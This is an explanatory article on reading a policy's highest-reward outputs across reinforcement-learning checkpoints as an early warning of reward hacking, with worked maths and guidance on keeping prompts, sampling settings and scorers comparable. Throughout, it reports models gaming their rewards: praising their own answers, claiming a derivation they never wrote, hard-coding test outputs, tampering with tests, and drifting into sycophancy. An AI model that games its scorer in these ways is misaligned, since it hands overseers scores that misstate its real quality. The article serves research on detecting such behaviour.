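# Tracking the highest-reward outputs across training checkpoints as an early warning of reward hacking

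## What does it mean to track the highest-reward outputs during training?

Tracking the highest-reward outputs is a way to monitor a language model during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, an automatic measure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that its later answers score better. Engineers save copies of the model at intervals, have each copy answer the same questions, and read its highest-scoring answers, comparing them with those of earlier copies. They do this because a model can learn to raise its score without doing the task any better.

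Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a failure in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to follow instructions. A larger model acted as the judge, grading each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to the grade of any answer that praised itself. The bonus made little difference for more than 400 training steps. By about step 478, self-praise had spread to a noticeable share of the top-scoring answers, and the total score kept rising while the grade without the bonus stalled or fell. The finished model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, compared with 31.7 before this training and 33.3 for a copy trained without the bonus.

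The *policy* is the model being trained, which gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy, or one full attempt at a task that takes many steps. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the policy at a given training step. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, which in the example is the grade plus the bonus. It can come from a reward model, a judge model or an automatic test. A *gold metric* is a separate measure of quality that training does not optimise, and is more trusted and usually more expensive. In the example, the grade without the bonus is an imperfect gold metric because it is also part of the proxy reward. *Reward hacking*, or exploitation, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the quality it stands for. A *shortcut* is a specific behaviour that does this, such as praising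 one's own answer.

### How training spreads a shortcut

Wang, Hao and colleagues used a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts; Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, for instance, drew 16. The judge scores them all. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rollout's *advantage*:

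advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update to the model's weights makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy gives four answers to a prompt. The judge would grade them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on quality alone, but the last one also includes self-praise, so it scores 1.1. The group mean is 0.8. The self-praising answer gets an advantage of about 1.4 and the best answer about 0.5, so the update favours a mediocre answer with self-praise roughly three times as strongly as a good one without it, and this effect accumulates over hundreds of steps.

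This can happen without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with an ordinary judge and an ordinary rubric. One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, under an extra constraint. After 600 steps, one model wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The answer received the maximum score of 1.000. A second model, which had gone through a different preparatory stage, wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648. A search for self-descriptive phrases and references to the rubric flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses. When the same judge regraded those responses with instructions to give no credit for bare claims, the model's overall score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404.

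*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which He and colleagues saw models write long self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges. The shortcuts differ with the scoring method. Coding agents scored by unit tests may hard-code the expected outputs or copy a reference implementation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

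Wang, Hao and colleagues also define reward hacking formally. They write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise, and say that reward hacking occurs when the average bias term is growing while average true quality is flat or falling. This definition is narrow for early warning, because the bias term can grow while true quality is still rising. A reader who spots the shortcut during that period does so before any measure of quality declines. The broader definition above includes that period.

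### The rise and fall of the gold metric

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard picture of how proxy and gold rewards diverge. The researchers wanted to measure true quality repeatedly during training, but human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

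The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, peaked, and then fell. The researchers plotted both against distance from the starting policy instead of training steps, taking the distance d to be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far one policy's output distribution has moved from another's. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

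where α reflects the early gain per unit of distance and β how quickly further optimisation eats into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a smaller β means a later peak. A larger policy did not change the picture much. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

Computing the peak in advance, so that training can stop there, requires fitting α and β to gold scores, which are scarce in an ordinary training run.

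Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with judge models and rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge from another developer grade the same answers on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. That score then declined, and was still below its peak at step 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped about 22 points from its peak.

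The fall after the peak can be reduced or prevented, though. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models and scored each answer with five reward models, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original policy, this prevented the fall over 3,000 training steps. With one reward model, preventing it took a drift penalty 20 times larger, which hurt performance. Retraining the reward model in rounds also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

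*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of systems that draw several outputs and keep the one with the best score. Depending on conditions, true quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline at once, or decline and then recover. An imperfect proxy can be harmless if it is wrong by the same constant for every output, because it still ranks the outputs correctly.

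### Why the gold metric is a late alarm

Cost is the first obstacle to monitoring a gold metric and stopping training when it drops. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment costs 20 times as much as the training judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps. Human evaluation costs even more. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls it the gold standard but reserves it for choosing the final model because it is too slow and expensive during training. The same guide prices human preference labels at $2 to $5 per comparison, so 500 comparisons at each of 30 checkpoints would cost between $30,000 and $75,000 for a single run. According to Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, the usual result is that the loss falls, the reward curve looks healthy, and nobody learns of the problem until a quality review after deployment.

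A gold metric is also an average over many outputs, so it moves only once quality has changed in enough of them. In the medical run, the gold score fell from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. A three-point drop over a few hundred steps is hard to tell from noise at any one evaluation, and an engineer who waits for a clear trend will have trained well past the best checkpoint.

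Sometimes the gold metric never falls. Wahi reports a case from prompt optimisation, where the system revises its instructions and the model's weights stay fixed. One revision raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change, so an alarm triggered by a decline would have missed the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that too much training can leave a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even where no one can measure reward hacking.

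The gold metric is still the best evidence of whether a suspicious pattern is doing harm, but that evidence tends to come late.

### The practice in five steps

1. Choose a set of prompts before training starts and keep it unchanged through the run. This is the *fixed prompt set*.
2. At each checkpoint under review, sample several outputs for every prompt, with the same sampling settings each time.
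3. Score all of them with the proxy reward, the same score that training maximises.
4. Read the outputs with the highest scores, using one stated rule to pick them. These outputs are the *top-scored set*.
5. Compare them with the top-scored sets of earlier checkpoints. Look for anything that has become more common, and ask whether it deserves the score it gets.

Readers start with the highest-scoring outputs because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so an oddity among them at one checkpoint may be typical of the policy a few hundred steps later. The physics answer above, which had a perfect score but no derivation, is the kind of output they hope to catch. A reader can see that something is wrong with it without a gold metric.

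Engineers already read the highest-reward outputs, but usually only once and late. Roitman's guide covers the case where reward rises while quality declines. One of its diagnostic steps is to read the 20 highest-reward responses and look for a shared pattern, such as all opening with "Great question!", all using bullet points, or all hedging too much. This is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but it comes too late to serve as a warning, because someone has already noticed the decline by then.

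A single reading also lacks a baseline. If 15 of the 20 answers use bullet points, that may be a shortcut, or the model may have written that way before training began. In one of Wang, Hao and colleagues' runs on health questions, the judge gave a bonus for a stock closing phrase such as "feel free to ask". Any one answer with that ending just looks polite, so the shortcut is visible only when checkpoints are compared and the phrase goes from rare to routine among high-scoring answers. The researchers therefore advise human auditors to pick a candidate shortcut and measure how common it is at a series of checkpoints, rather than inspect only the latest high-scoring outputs. The series also shows when the change happened, which an engineer needs to know to choose a checkpoint to go back to.

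The other habit is to watch the reward curve, the plot of average proxy reward against training steps. This takes no extra computation, since training computes the scores anyway, but the curve rises for both real improvement and exploitation. It can also miss a large difference between runs, as Yang and colleagues found on the science questions. They compared ordinary training with a variant that left out a random half or so of the rubric's criteria at each step, which makes any one criterion harder to exploit. Late in training, average reward on the training task was nearly the same, at 94.8 for ordinary training and 95.7 for the variant, but the stronger judge scored them 50.4 and 57.4 on the separate benchmark.

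The reward curve does show collapse, a failure in which training breaks down and the proxy reward falls. Noticing the drop doesn't require reading outputs, although reading them may help explain it. One cause of collapse is that the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Wang, Shi and colleagues had to filter out mismatched rollouts to keep some of their runs stable.

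Harmless changes of style can cause false alarms, because they also appear in the top-scored set. A policy may drift towards shorter paragraphs or a new way of opening its answers with no effect on quality, and a comparison across checkpoints will detect this as readily as self-praise. A change in the top outputs is therefore a reason to look closer. It becomes evidence of exploitation when the new behaviour earns reward that the rest of the answer does not justify. Regrading is one way to check this. The physics model, for example, lost half its score once the judge stopped rewarding claims.

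## Why might the highest-scoring outputs show a problem before average quality falls?

A shortcut raises the scores of the outputs that use it, so these outputs gather near the top of the ranking while they are still too rare to affect average quality much. As training makes the shortcut more common, average quality falls.

### How a rare shortcut fills the top of the ranking

The arithmetic starts from the formula that Wang, Hao and colleagues used to define reward hacking:

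proxy reward = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is what the scorer adds or subtracts for a feature unrelated to quality, such as the 0.5 bonus for self-praise. Noise is random error, such as the difference between a judge model's grades when it scores the same answer twice. Selecting outputs with a high total favors better answers, but it also favors lucky grades and shortcuts.

Leave noise out for the moment. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that 1% of outputs use a shortcut worth 2 points, and that good and bad answers are equally likely to use it. Now look only at outputs that score above 2.5. An honest output needs a quality above 2.5 to get there, which has a probability of 0.0062. An output with the shortcut needs a quality above only 0.5, which has a probability of 0.3085. So the shares of all outputs that land above 2.5 are:

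- with the shortcut: 0.01 × 0.3085 ≈ 0.0031
- without it: 0.99 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0061

About a third of the outputs above 2.5 therefore use a shortcut that appears in only one output in a hundred overall. The higher the cut-off, the stronger the effect:

| Outputs included | Share of all outputs | Share of these that use the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1% |
| Score above 0.5 | 31% | 3% |
| Score above 1.5 | 7% | 9% |
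| Score above 2.5 | 0.9% | 33% |
| Score above 3.5 | 0.09% | 74% |

An engineer who reads ten outputs scoring above 2.5 would find about three examples of the shortcut, while ten random outputs would most likely contain none. Getting those ten would require sampling and scoring roughly 1,100 outputs, but the scoring is automatic. The examples would also stand out because their quality is low for their scores. Above 2.5, outputs with the shortcut have an average quality of 1.1, compared with 2.8 for honest outputs. Meanwhile, the shortcut has raised the average proxy reward by just 0.02, too little to notice on a reward curve, and has not changed average quality.

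Noise weakens the effect. If the score also includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, outputs that use the shortcut make up about 18% of the top 0.8% instead of a third, because the noise lifts more outputs without the shortcut into that group.

Noise alone can't explain why quality eventually falls, though. Gao and colleagues worked out what happens when a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. For an output that scores some amount above average, the expected gain in quality is that amount multiplied by

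variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variances, an output that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores fell while proxy scores kept rising, so they concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or another effect was involved.

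A shortcut can produce that reversal. In the example without noise, outputs that score 3 and outputs that score 3.6 both have an expected quality of about 2.3. Expected quality barely rises in this range because the extra score increasingly comes from the shortcut. If the shortcut were worth more than 2 points, expected quality would fall over part of the range as scores rose.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that exploitation increased with the score in a large training run at ByteDance. The researchers added five million new prompts to an original set of one million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then gradually declined. To find out why, the researchers examined the rewards on the new prompts. Their reward model compared each output with a reference answer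 and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. The references were demanding. For reasoning tasks, they were known correct solutions. For other tasks, another reward model chose the best of several outputs from the model before reinforcement learning.

About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so the policy appeared to be beating strong references on those prompts. When Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that many exploited the reward model and were worse than the references. The hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores. They therefore trained on only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, together with the original set.

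This is good evidence that exploitation can concentrate among the highest-scoring outputs in practice, and that a reader can recognise it there. It is weaker evidence about timing. The researchers compared outputs by score, not by training step, and they started reading them because performance was already disappointing.

### From the top of one checkpoint to the bulk of a later one

The case for an early warning also depends on how far training turns today's top outputs into tomorrow's typical ones.

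In a common version of reinforcement learning, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two policies, so a small β allows a lot of drift. The policy that maximises this combination has an exact form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

At the optimum, shifting a little probability between two outputs for the same prompt can't improve the total, so the difference in their rewards must equal the difference in their penalties. Each output's penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Each extra point of reward therefore adds 1/β to that logarithm, which multiplies the ratio by exp(1/β).

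Small bonuses can have large effects under this rule. If a shortcut earns a bonus of 0.5 and β is 0.1, the rule multiplies the probability of an output with the shortcut by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, relative to an equally good output without it. If the shortcut is unrelated to quality, its overall odds rise by the same factor. A shortcut that starts in 1% of outputs, or at odds of 1 to 99, would rise to odds of 148 to 99, or about 60% of outputs.

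Training approaches such a policy gradually. If the exponent for the shortcut grows from 0 to 5 in equal steps, the shortcut's prevalence rises from 1% to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17%, 36% and 60%. Most of the growth comes late. Similarly, self-praise in the experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues stayed marginal for more than 400 steps before rising sharply. Real training may not follow this path exactly, but Gao and colleagues found some support for treating a weaker penalty like longer training. In their runs, a KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

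So far the shortcut hasn't lowered the quality of the outputs that use it, so average quality never falls. It would fall only if the shortcut replaced real work. Suppose, in the example with the normal distribution, that using the shortcut lowers quality by 3 points while the scorer adds 5 points for it. The shortcut still raises the score by 2, so the table above doesn't change.

Now let training increase λ, which stands for 1/β. Two things happen at once. The underlying quality of the work, before any loss from the shortcut, rises by λ, and the share p of outputs that use the shortcut grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p). Average quality is

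λ − 3p

and its rate of change is 1 − 6p(1 − p). Early on, the improvement in the underlying work outweighs the damage. Average quality peaks when the shortcut reaches about 21% of all outputs, and then falls until most outputs use it. Yet the shortcut already appeared in a third of the outputs above 2.5 at the start, when its overall prevalence was 1%. Everything between those two points is potential lead time. How many training steps that represents depends on how fast the run moves, which the calculation can't supply.

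### What the best of 64 samples can preview

An engineer can roughly preview this reweighting without further training by using *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Like training, this shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs.

Suppose an output scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's outputs for that prompt, and that no two scores are equal. Best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. With n = 64, this factor is nearly 64 for the very best outputs and practically zero for a median one. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

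KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, that is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In the worked example, 1% of all outputs use the shortcut, compared with about 9% of best-of-16 outputs and 21% of best-of-64 outputs.

Best-of-64 sampling closely resembles the exponential rule when scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 64 samples then scores about 2.3 standard deviations above average. A policy reweighted by the exponential rule reaches the same average score with a KL divergence of about 2.7 nats, compared with 3.2 nats for best-of-64.

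There is also experimental evidence. Gao and colleagues optimised against the same kinds of reward model with both methods, and best-of-n produced its own rise and fall in the gold score. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it on values up to 60,000. Selection from a fixed policy was thus enough to reveal errors in the reward model that made quality fall.

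However, a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from selection is not equivalent to 3.2 nats from training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, whereas each training step builds on the last, and some of the resulting movement may be unrelated to reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score and eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

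The highest-scoring of 64 outputs at a checkpoint is therefore most like the output of a later policy whose average proxy reward is equally high. This comparison is useful because an engineer can measure both rewards. It doesn't predict at which step training will reach that policy, or whether training will raise the reward in the same way.

### Predicting which behaviours will spread

Self-praise is an easy case because the bonus rewards it directly. Often an engineer sees that a behaviour is common among the top outputs but doesn't know whether training will spread it. That depends on how strongly the behaviour correlates with what training reinforces.

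Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are trying to make this kind of prediction quantitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Discussion of how traits change currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and measurements would give people a shared way to test those arguments. The researchers report that they verified the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They ultimately want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can intervene on the cause.

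A separate group at Cambridge derived an explicit formula for how traits spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give every output a trait score s, which could be 1 if the output praises itself and 0 if it doesn't. They write ω for the factor by which a training update multiplies the output's probability. The average trait score after the update is the old average of ω × s. Subtracting the old average of s, and using the fact that ω must average to 1, gives

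change in average trait = covariance of ω and s

Biologists know this as a form of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that is either present or absent, with prevalence p, it becomes

change in prevalence = p(1 − p) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it)

The factor p(1 − p) helps explain why overall prevalence is a slow indicator. If the difference in ω is 0.2, one update adds about 0.2 percentage points when prevalence is 1%. The same pressure adds 4.2 points, or 21 times as much, when prevalence is 30%. Even when the trait is rare, a sign of this pressure is that the trait is far more common among the top outputs than among all outputs.

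The highest-scoring outputs give only an indirect sign, because the formula contains ω rather than the reward. The two are usually correlated, since training is designed to make high-reward outputs more likely, but a drift penalty, a noisy batch or a quirk of the algorithm can weaken the correlation. Computing ω requires the probability of the same output under two successive checkpoints, so it can be used to confirm what an update did but not to predict what the next one will do.

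The formula holds exactly when all the probabilities are known, but it still needs testing with a limited number of sampled outputs. Soubki and colleagues first used a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, which let them calculate everything exactly. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality and never on the trait. The trait still became more common when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality.

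They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with only half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. They measured sycophancy by how far a wrong hint pulled the model towards the suggested answer on a fixed set of 512 questions. Over 100 updates, the formula's estimates closely tracked the measured changes in sycophancy. This is encouraging, but the model was much smaller than a frontier model, and multiple-choice arithmetic is very different from writing software.

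Soubki and colleagues call the spread of an unrewarded trait *hitchhiking*. It is one cause of harmless style changes. For example, if the best answers in a run happen to use short paragraphs, short paragraphs will spread even though paragraph length doesn't affect the score.

### When the top gives no lead

The highest-scoring outputs can give an early warning only if the policy already produces the shortcut. In the formula above, a trait with a prevalence of zero stays at zero, and in the toy experiment a trait that no response displayed could neither rise nor fall. Wahi notes that best-of-n has the same limitation, because it returns only outputs that the original policy sampled. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the shortcut has to be common enough to turn up in the sample. If it appears in one output in 10,000, a set of 64 samples has a 0.6%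 chance of containing it. Between two reviews, training may draw many thousands of rollouts, one of which contains the shortcut, and start reinforcing it. The reviewers would then see nothing unusual at one checkpoint and an established habit at the next.

To appear among the highest-scoring outputs, the shortcut must also lift answers above honest work. Suppose only very poor answers use it, with an average quality of −3. The 2-point gain brings their average score to −1, and they make up 0.04% of the outputs above 2.5, compared with 1% of all outputs. Their scarcity at the top is often reassuring, because training tends to suppress a behaviour that scores badly. But group relative policy optimisation compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. On a prompt so hard that every honest attempt fails, a weak answer with a shortcut can be the best in its group and receive a large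 positive advantage, even though its score is far too low for a list of the best outputs across all prompts. Training can then spread the shortcut on hard prompts while that list shows no sign of it.

Finally, the scores must separate the outputs. A coding task with a pass/fail reward gives every passing solution the same score, so the "top" consists of everything that passed. Suppose 1% of solutions use a shortcut that always passes, and 40% of honest solutions pass. The shortcut then makes up only about 2.5% of passing solutions. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because once several pass, breaking ties at random just picks a random passing solution. The KL divergence of best-of-n can't exceed about 0.9 nats here, however large n becomes, so the formula with log n greatly overstates how selective it is. The shortcut still has an advantage in training because it always passes, but it is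 hard to find by reading passing solutions. It is much easier to find on difficult problems. If only 1% of honest solutions pass, about half of all passing solutions use the shortcut. Ties can also develop during a run when a judge has a maximum grade, because once many outputs reach it, the ranking no longer separates good answers from exploitative ones.

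## How should prompts, samples and comparisons be chosen so that checkpoints are comparable?

The top-scored outputs can differ between two checkpoints because training changed the policy, or because the prompts, the sampling settings, the scorer or the rule for picking outputs changed. An engineer can attribute the difference to training only if those other four things are held constant.

### The prompts

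If one review uses mostly maths questions and the next uses mostly requests for advice, friendly closing phrases will seem to be spreading even if the policy hasn't changed. A fixed prompt set prevents this and lets a reader compare different checkpoints' answers to the same question.

The prompt set should cover every type of task in the run, because a shortcut may turn up in only one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added a reward bonus for polite or reassuring closings. The policy learned to exploit it when trained on health questions but not when trained on instruction following. The reverse happened with a bonus for a rigid three-part structure. The researchers suspect that each behaviour was too rare in the other domain for the policy to discover it. Each run used a single domain, so it's unclear how far a shortcut learned on one type of task would spread to others in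 a mixed run. An engineer who reviews only one type would miss any shortcut that didn't spread to it. The set should also include prompts that the starting policy rarely answers well, since a weak answer that uses a shortcut can get the highest reward in its group on those prompts.

The prompts and near-copies of them should stay out of the training data, or the policy will adapt to them more than to other prompts and may memorise answers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's open recipe for training a model after its initial pre-training, describes a simple screen that takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and drops any training sample containing at least half of them. For maths and knowledge tests, an exhaustive phrase search found 26 contaminated pairs, and a search by similarity of meaning, followed by manual checks, found another 42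 that phrase matching had missed.

A held-out prompt should still resemble the training prompts in its wording and instructions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which they could tamper with the test instead of solving the problem. The training prompt included an added sentence: "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time with that sentence in the prompt and almost never without it, so a fixed prompt set written in neutral language would have made them look honest.

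For this reason it helps to add a few recent training prompts and replace them at every review. *SimHack* (2026) offers one way to choose them, by estimating which training prompts do most to spread hacking to other prompts. In one of its coding environments, wrong solutions that passed only the example tests were fairly common and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. The top-ranked prompt was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the code listed for it returned stored answers for three grid sizes.

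The engineer can run new prompts on saved checkpoints, including the starting policy, to get results from earlier in training. These results should stay out of the trend for the fixed set, because prompts chosen for looking suspicious will show more exploitation than average.

### Sampling settings and the number of samples

*Temperature* controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. *Top-p* limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on three maths benchmarks. A model's accuracy varied by up to 15% when only the temperature changed, and by up to 8% when only top-p changed. On a test with 30 problems, the same model's accuracy also varied by up to 8% between computing clusters.

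Some researchers recommend giving each model its own best temperature, which makes sense for finding out which of several models can perform best. Checkpoint review should use the same temperature for every checkpoint, because a change of temperature would look like an effect of training. An engineer can't correct for that change afterwards with a fixed adjustment, since temperature affects models differently. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that higher temperatures often improved the results of models trained by reinforcement learning but steadily lowered those of a model trained to be more certain of its outputs.

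The sampling settings used in training are the natural choice, since training can reinforce only the outputs they produce. Outputs from routine validation may be a poor substitute. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), for example, used a top-p of 0.95 in training but 0.7 in validation to reduce variance. A lower top-p excludes more of the unlikely tokens, so validation could miss a rare shortcut that begins with one. The limit on output length should also stay the same across checkpoints. Chang and colleagues doubled theirs from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens partway through coding training, and a review that changed its limit to match would have compared truncated answers with complete ones.

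The number of samples per prompt matters because the highest reward tends to be higher in a larger sample. In the earlier worked example, an engineer who increased the samples per prompt from 16 to 64 between reviews would see the shortcut more than twice as often among the best outputs, even if the model had not been trained in between.

Scores vary somewhat even when everything except the random seed is held constant. *LongR* (2026) reports that one checkpoint scored between 35.79 and 37.77 on a long-document benchmark across three seeds. A two-point difference between checkpoints on that benchmark could therefore be due to chance.

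### One experiment, several verdicts

A small 2026 experiment illustrates how much conclusions about a training run can depend on how it is measured. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 grade-school maths problems, using a prompt with instructions to put the final answer between special tags.

In one run, the reward depended only on whether the tags were correct. Over 100 steps, the share of outputs with correct tags rose from 44% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. The reward curve showed a complete success because the reward didn't measure accuracy.

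The measured improvement also depended on how answers were extracted. A strict extractor read only the number between the tags, while another took the last number in the output. Training that rewarded correct answers found by the strict extractor raised accuracy from 10% to 27% by that measure, but only from 26.5% to 28.2% by the last-number measure. The model had mostly learned to use the tags, as the share of outputs containing them rose from 42% to 89%.

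A third run based its reward on the last number. Its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% with ordinary sampling, but fell from 46% to 32% on a separate set of problems with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, and a judge model reading the answers. The ranking of the runs also changed, with the strict-extractor run best under greedy decoding and worst under sampling.

The author ran each condition with only one random seed. The greedy test had 50 problems, so the fall from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven answers and could be chance. The collapse in the tag-only run is much too large to be chance. The untrained model scored about 44% with greedy decoding and 26.5% with sampling, graded on the last number both times, so switching methods between checkpoints could easily hide a training effect or create a false one. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement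 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same problem in published work, where reported gains can shrink once researchers match sampling budgets and stress-test the judges.

### One scorer for every checkpoint

The scorer determines which outputs a reviewer sees, so replacing it can change the top-scored set even when the outputs are identical. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three judge models. Switching versions replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. In the worst case, the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific critique of each one.

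Adjusting the new scores to the old scale doesn't solve this. If the new judge scores every output 0.2 points higher, subtracting 0.2 works. But the new judge may give very different scores to two outputs that tied under the old one, and no formula based on the old score can be used to predict which will be higher. Zhang and Yang found that the best adjustment of this kind removed less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals.

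It is safest to save the full text of every sampled output. If the scorer has to change, the engineer rescores all the outputs, reselects the top-scored set for each past checkpoint, and has reviewers read the outputs that are new to those sets. The same applies when developers deliberately change the reward during a run, because review should use the reward that training now maximises.

If another company hosts the scorer, it may change without the engineers knowing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. The researchers also lost access to one version midway through the study. A scorer with downloadable weights avoids both problems.

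To check whether the judge has changed, an engineer can rescore a fixed set of old outputs at every review. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed this idea for monitoring AI products. The outputs and their human labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. Li's statistical test identified an unannounced version change in all 60 trials. Frequent checking needs a test designed for it, because a more common test, repeated each time a new score arrived, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

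### Rules for choosing the top-scored set

Suppose a policy gives four answers to each of five prompts, two easy and three hard. The 0.71 on prompt C comes from a shortcut.

| Prompt | Scores |
|---|---|
| A (easy) | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 |
| B (easy) | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 |
| C (hard) | 0.71, 0.56, 0.55, 0.52 |
| D (hard) | 0.63, 0.60, 0.58, 0.57 |
| E (hard) | 0.61, 0.59, 0.54, 0.50 |

The common selection rules give very different reading lists:

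| Rule | Outputs chosen | Prompts covered | Finds the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one per prompt | 5 | All five | Yes |
| Best five overall | 5 | A and B | No |
| Top 25% | 5 | A and B | No |
| Score of at least 0.9 | 8 | A and B | No |

Selecting a fixed number of the highest-reward outputs overall is equivalent to selecting a top percentage, as long as the total number of outputs stays the same. Both methods can fill the list with answers to a few easy prompts. The shortcut is obvious only when compared with other answers to prompt C, where it scores 0.15 higher than the next best answer.

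Real reward models can have this problem even when no prompt is easier. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so training determines only the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the training loss. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied six reward models on a set of rated answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but for practically none of the variation in human ratings of the same answers.

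Chang and colleagues found an extreme difference in scores between datasets. They scored answers from three datasets in which people had marked one answer in each pair as better. The preferred answers averaged 17.06 points in the first dataset, 9.60 in the second and −4.23 in the third. Even the rejected answers in the first dataset averaged 12.08, higher than the preferred answers in the other two. A list of the highest-scoring outputs overall would consist almost entirely of answers from the first dataset.

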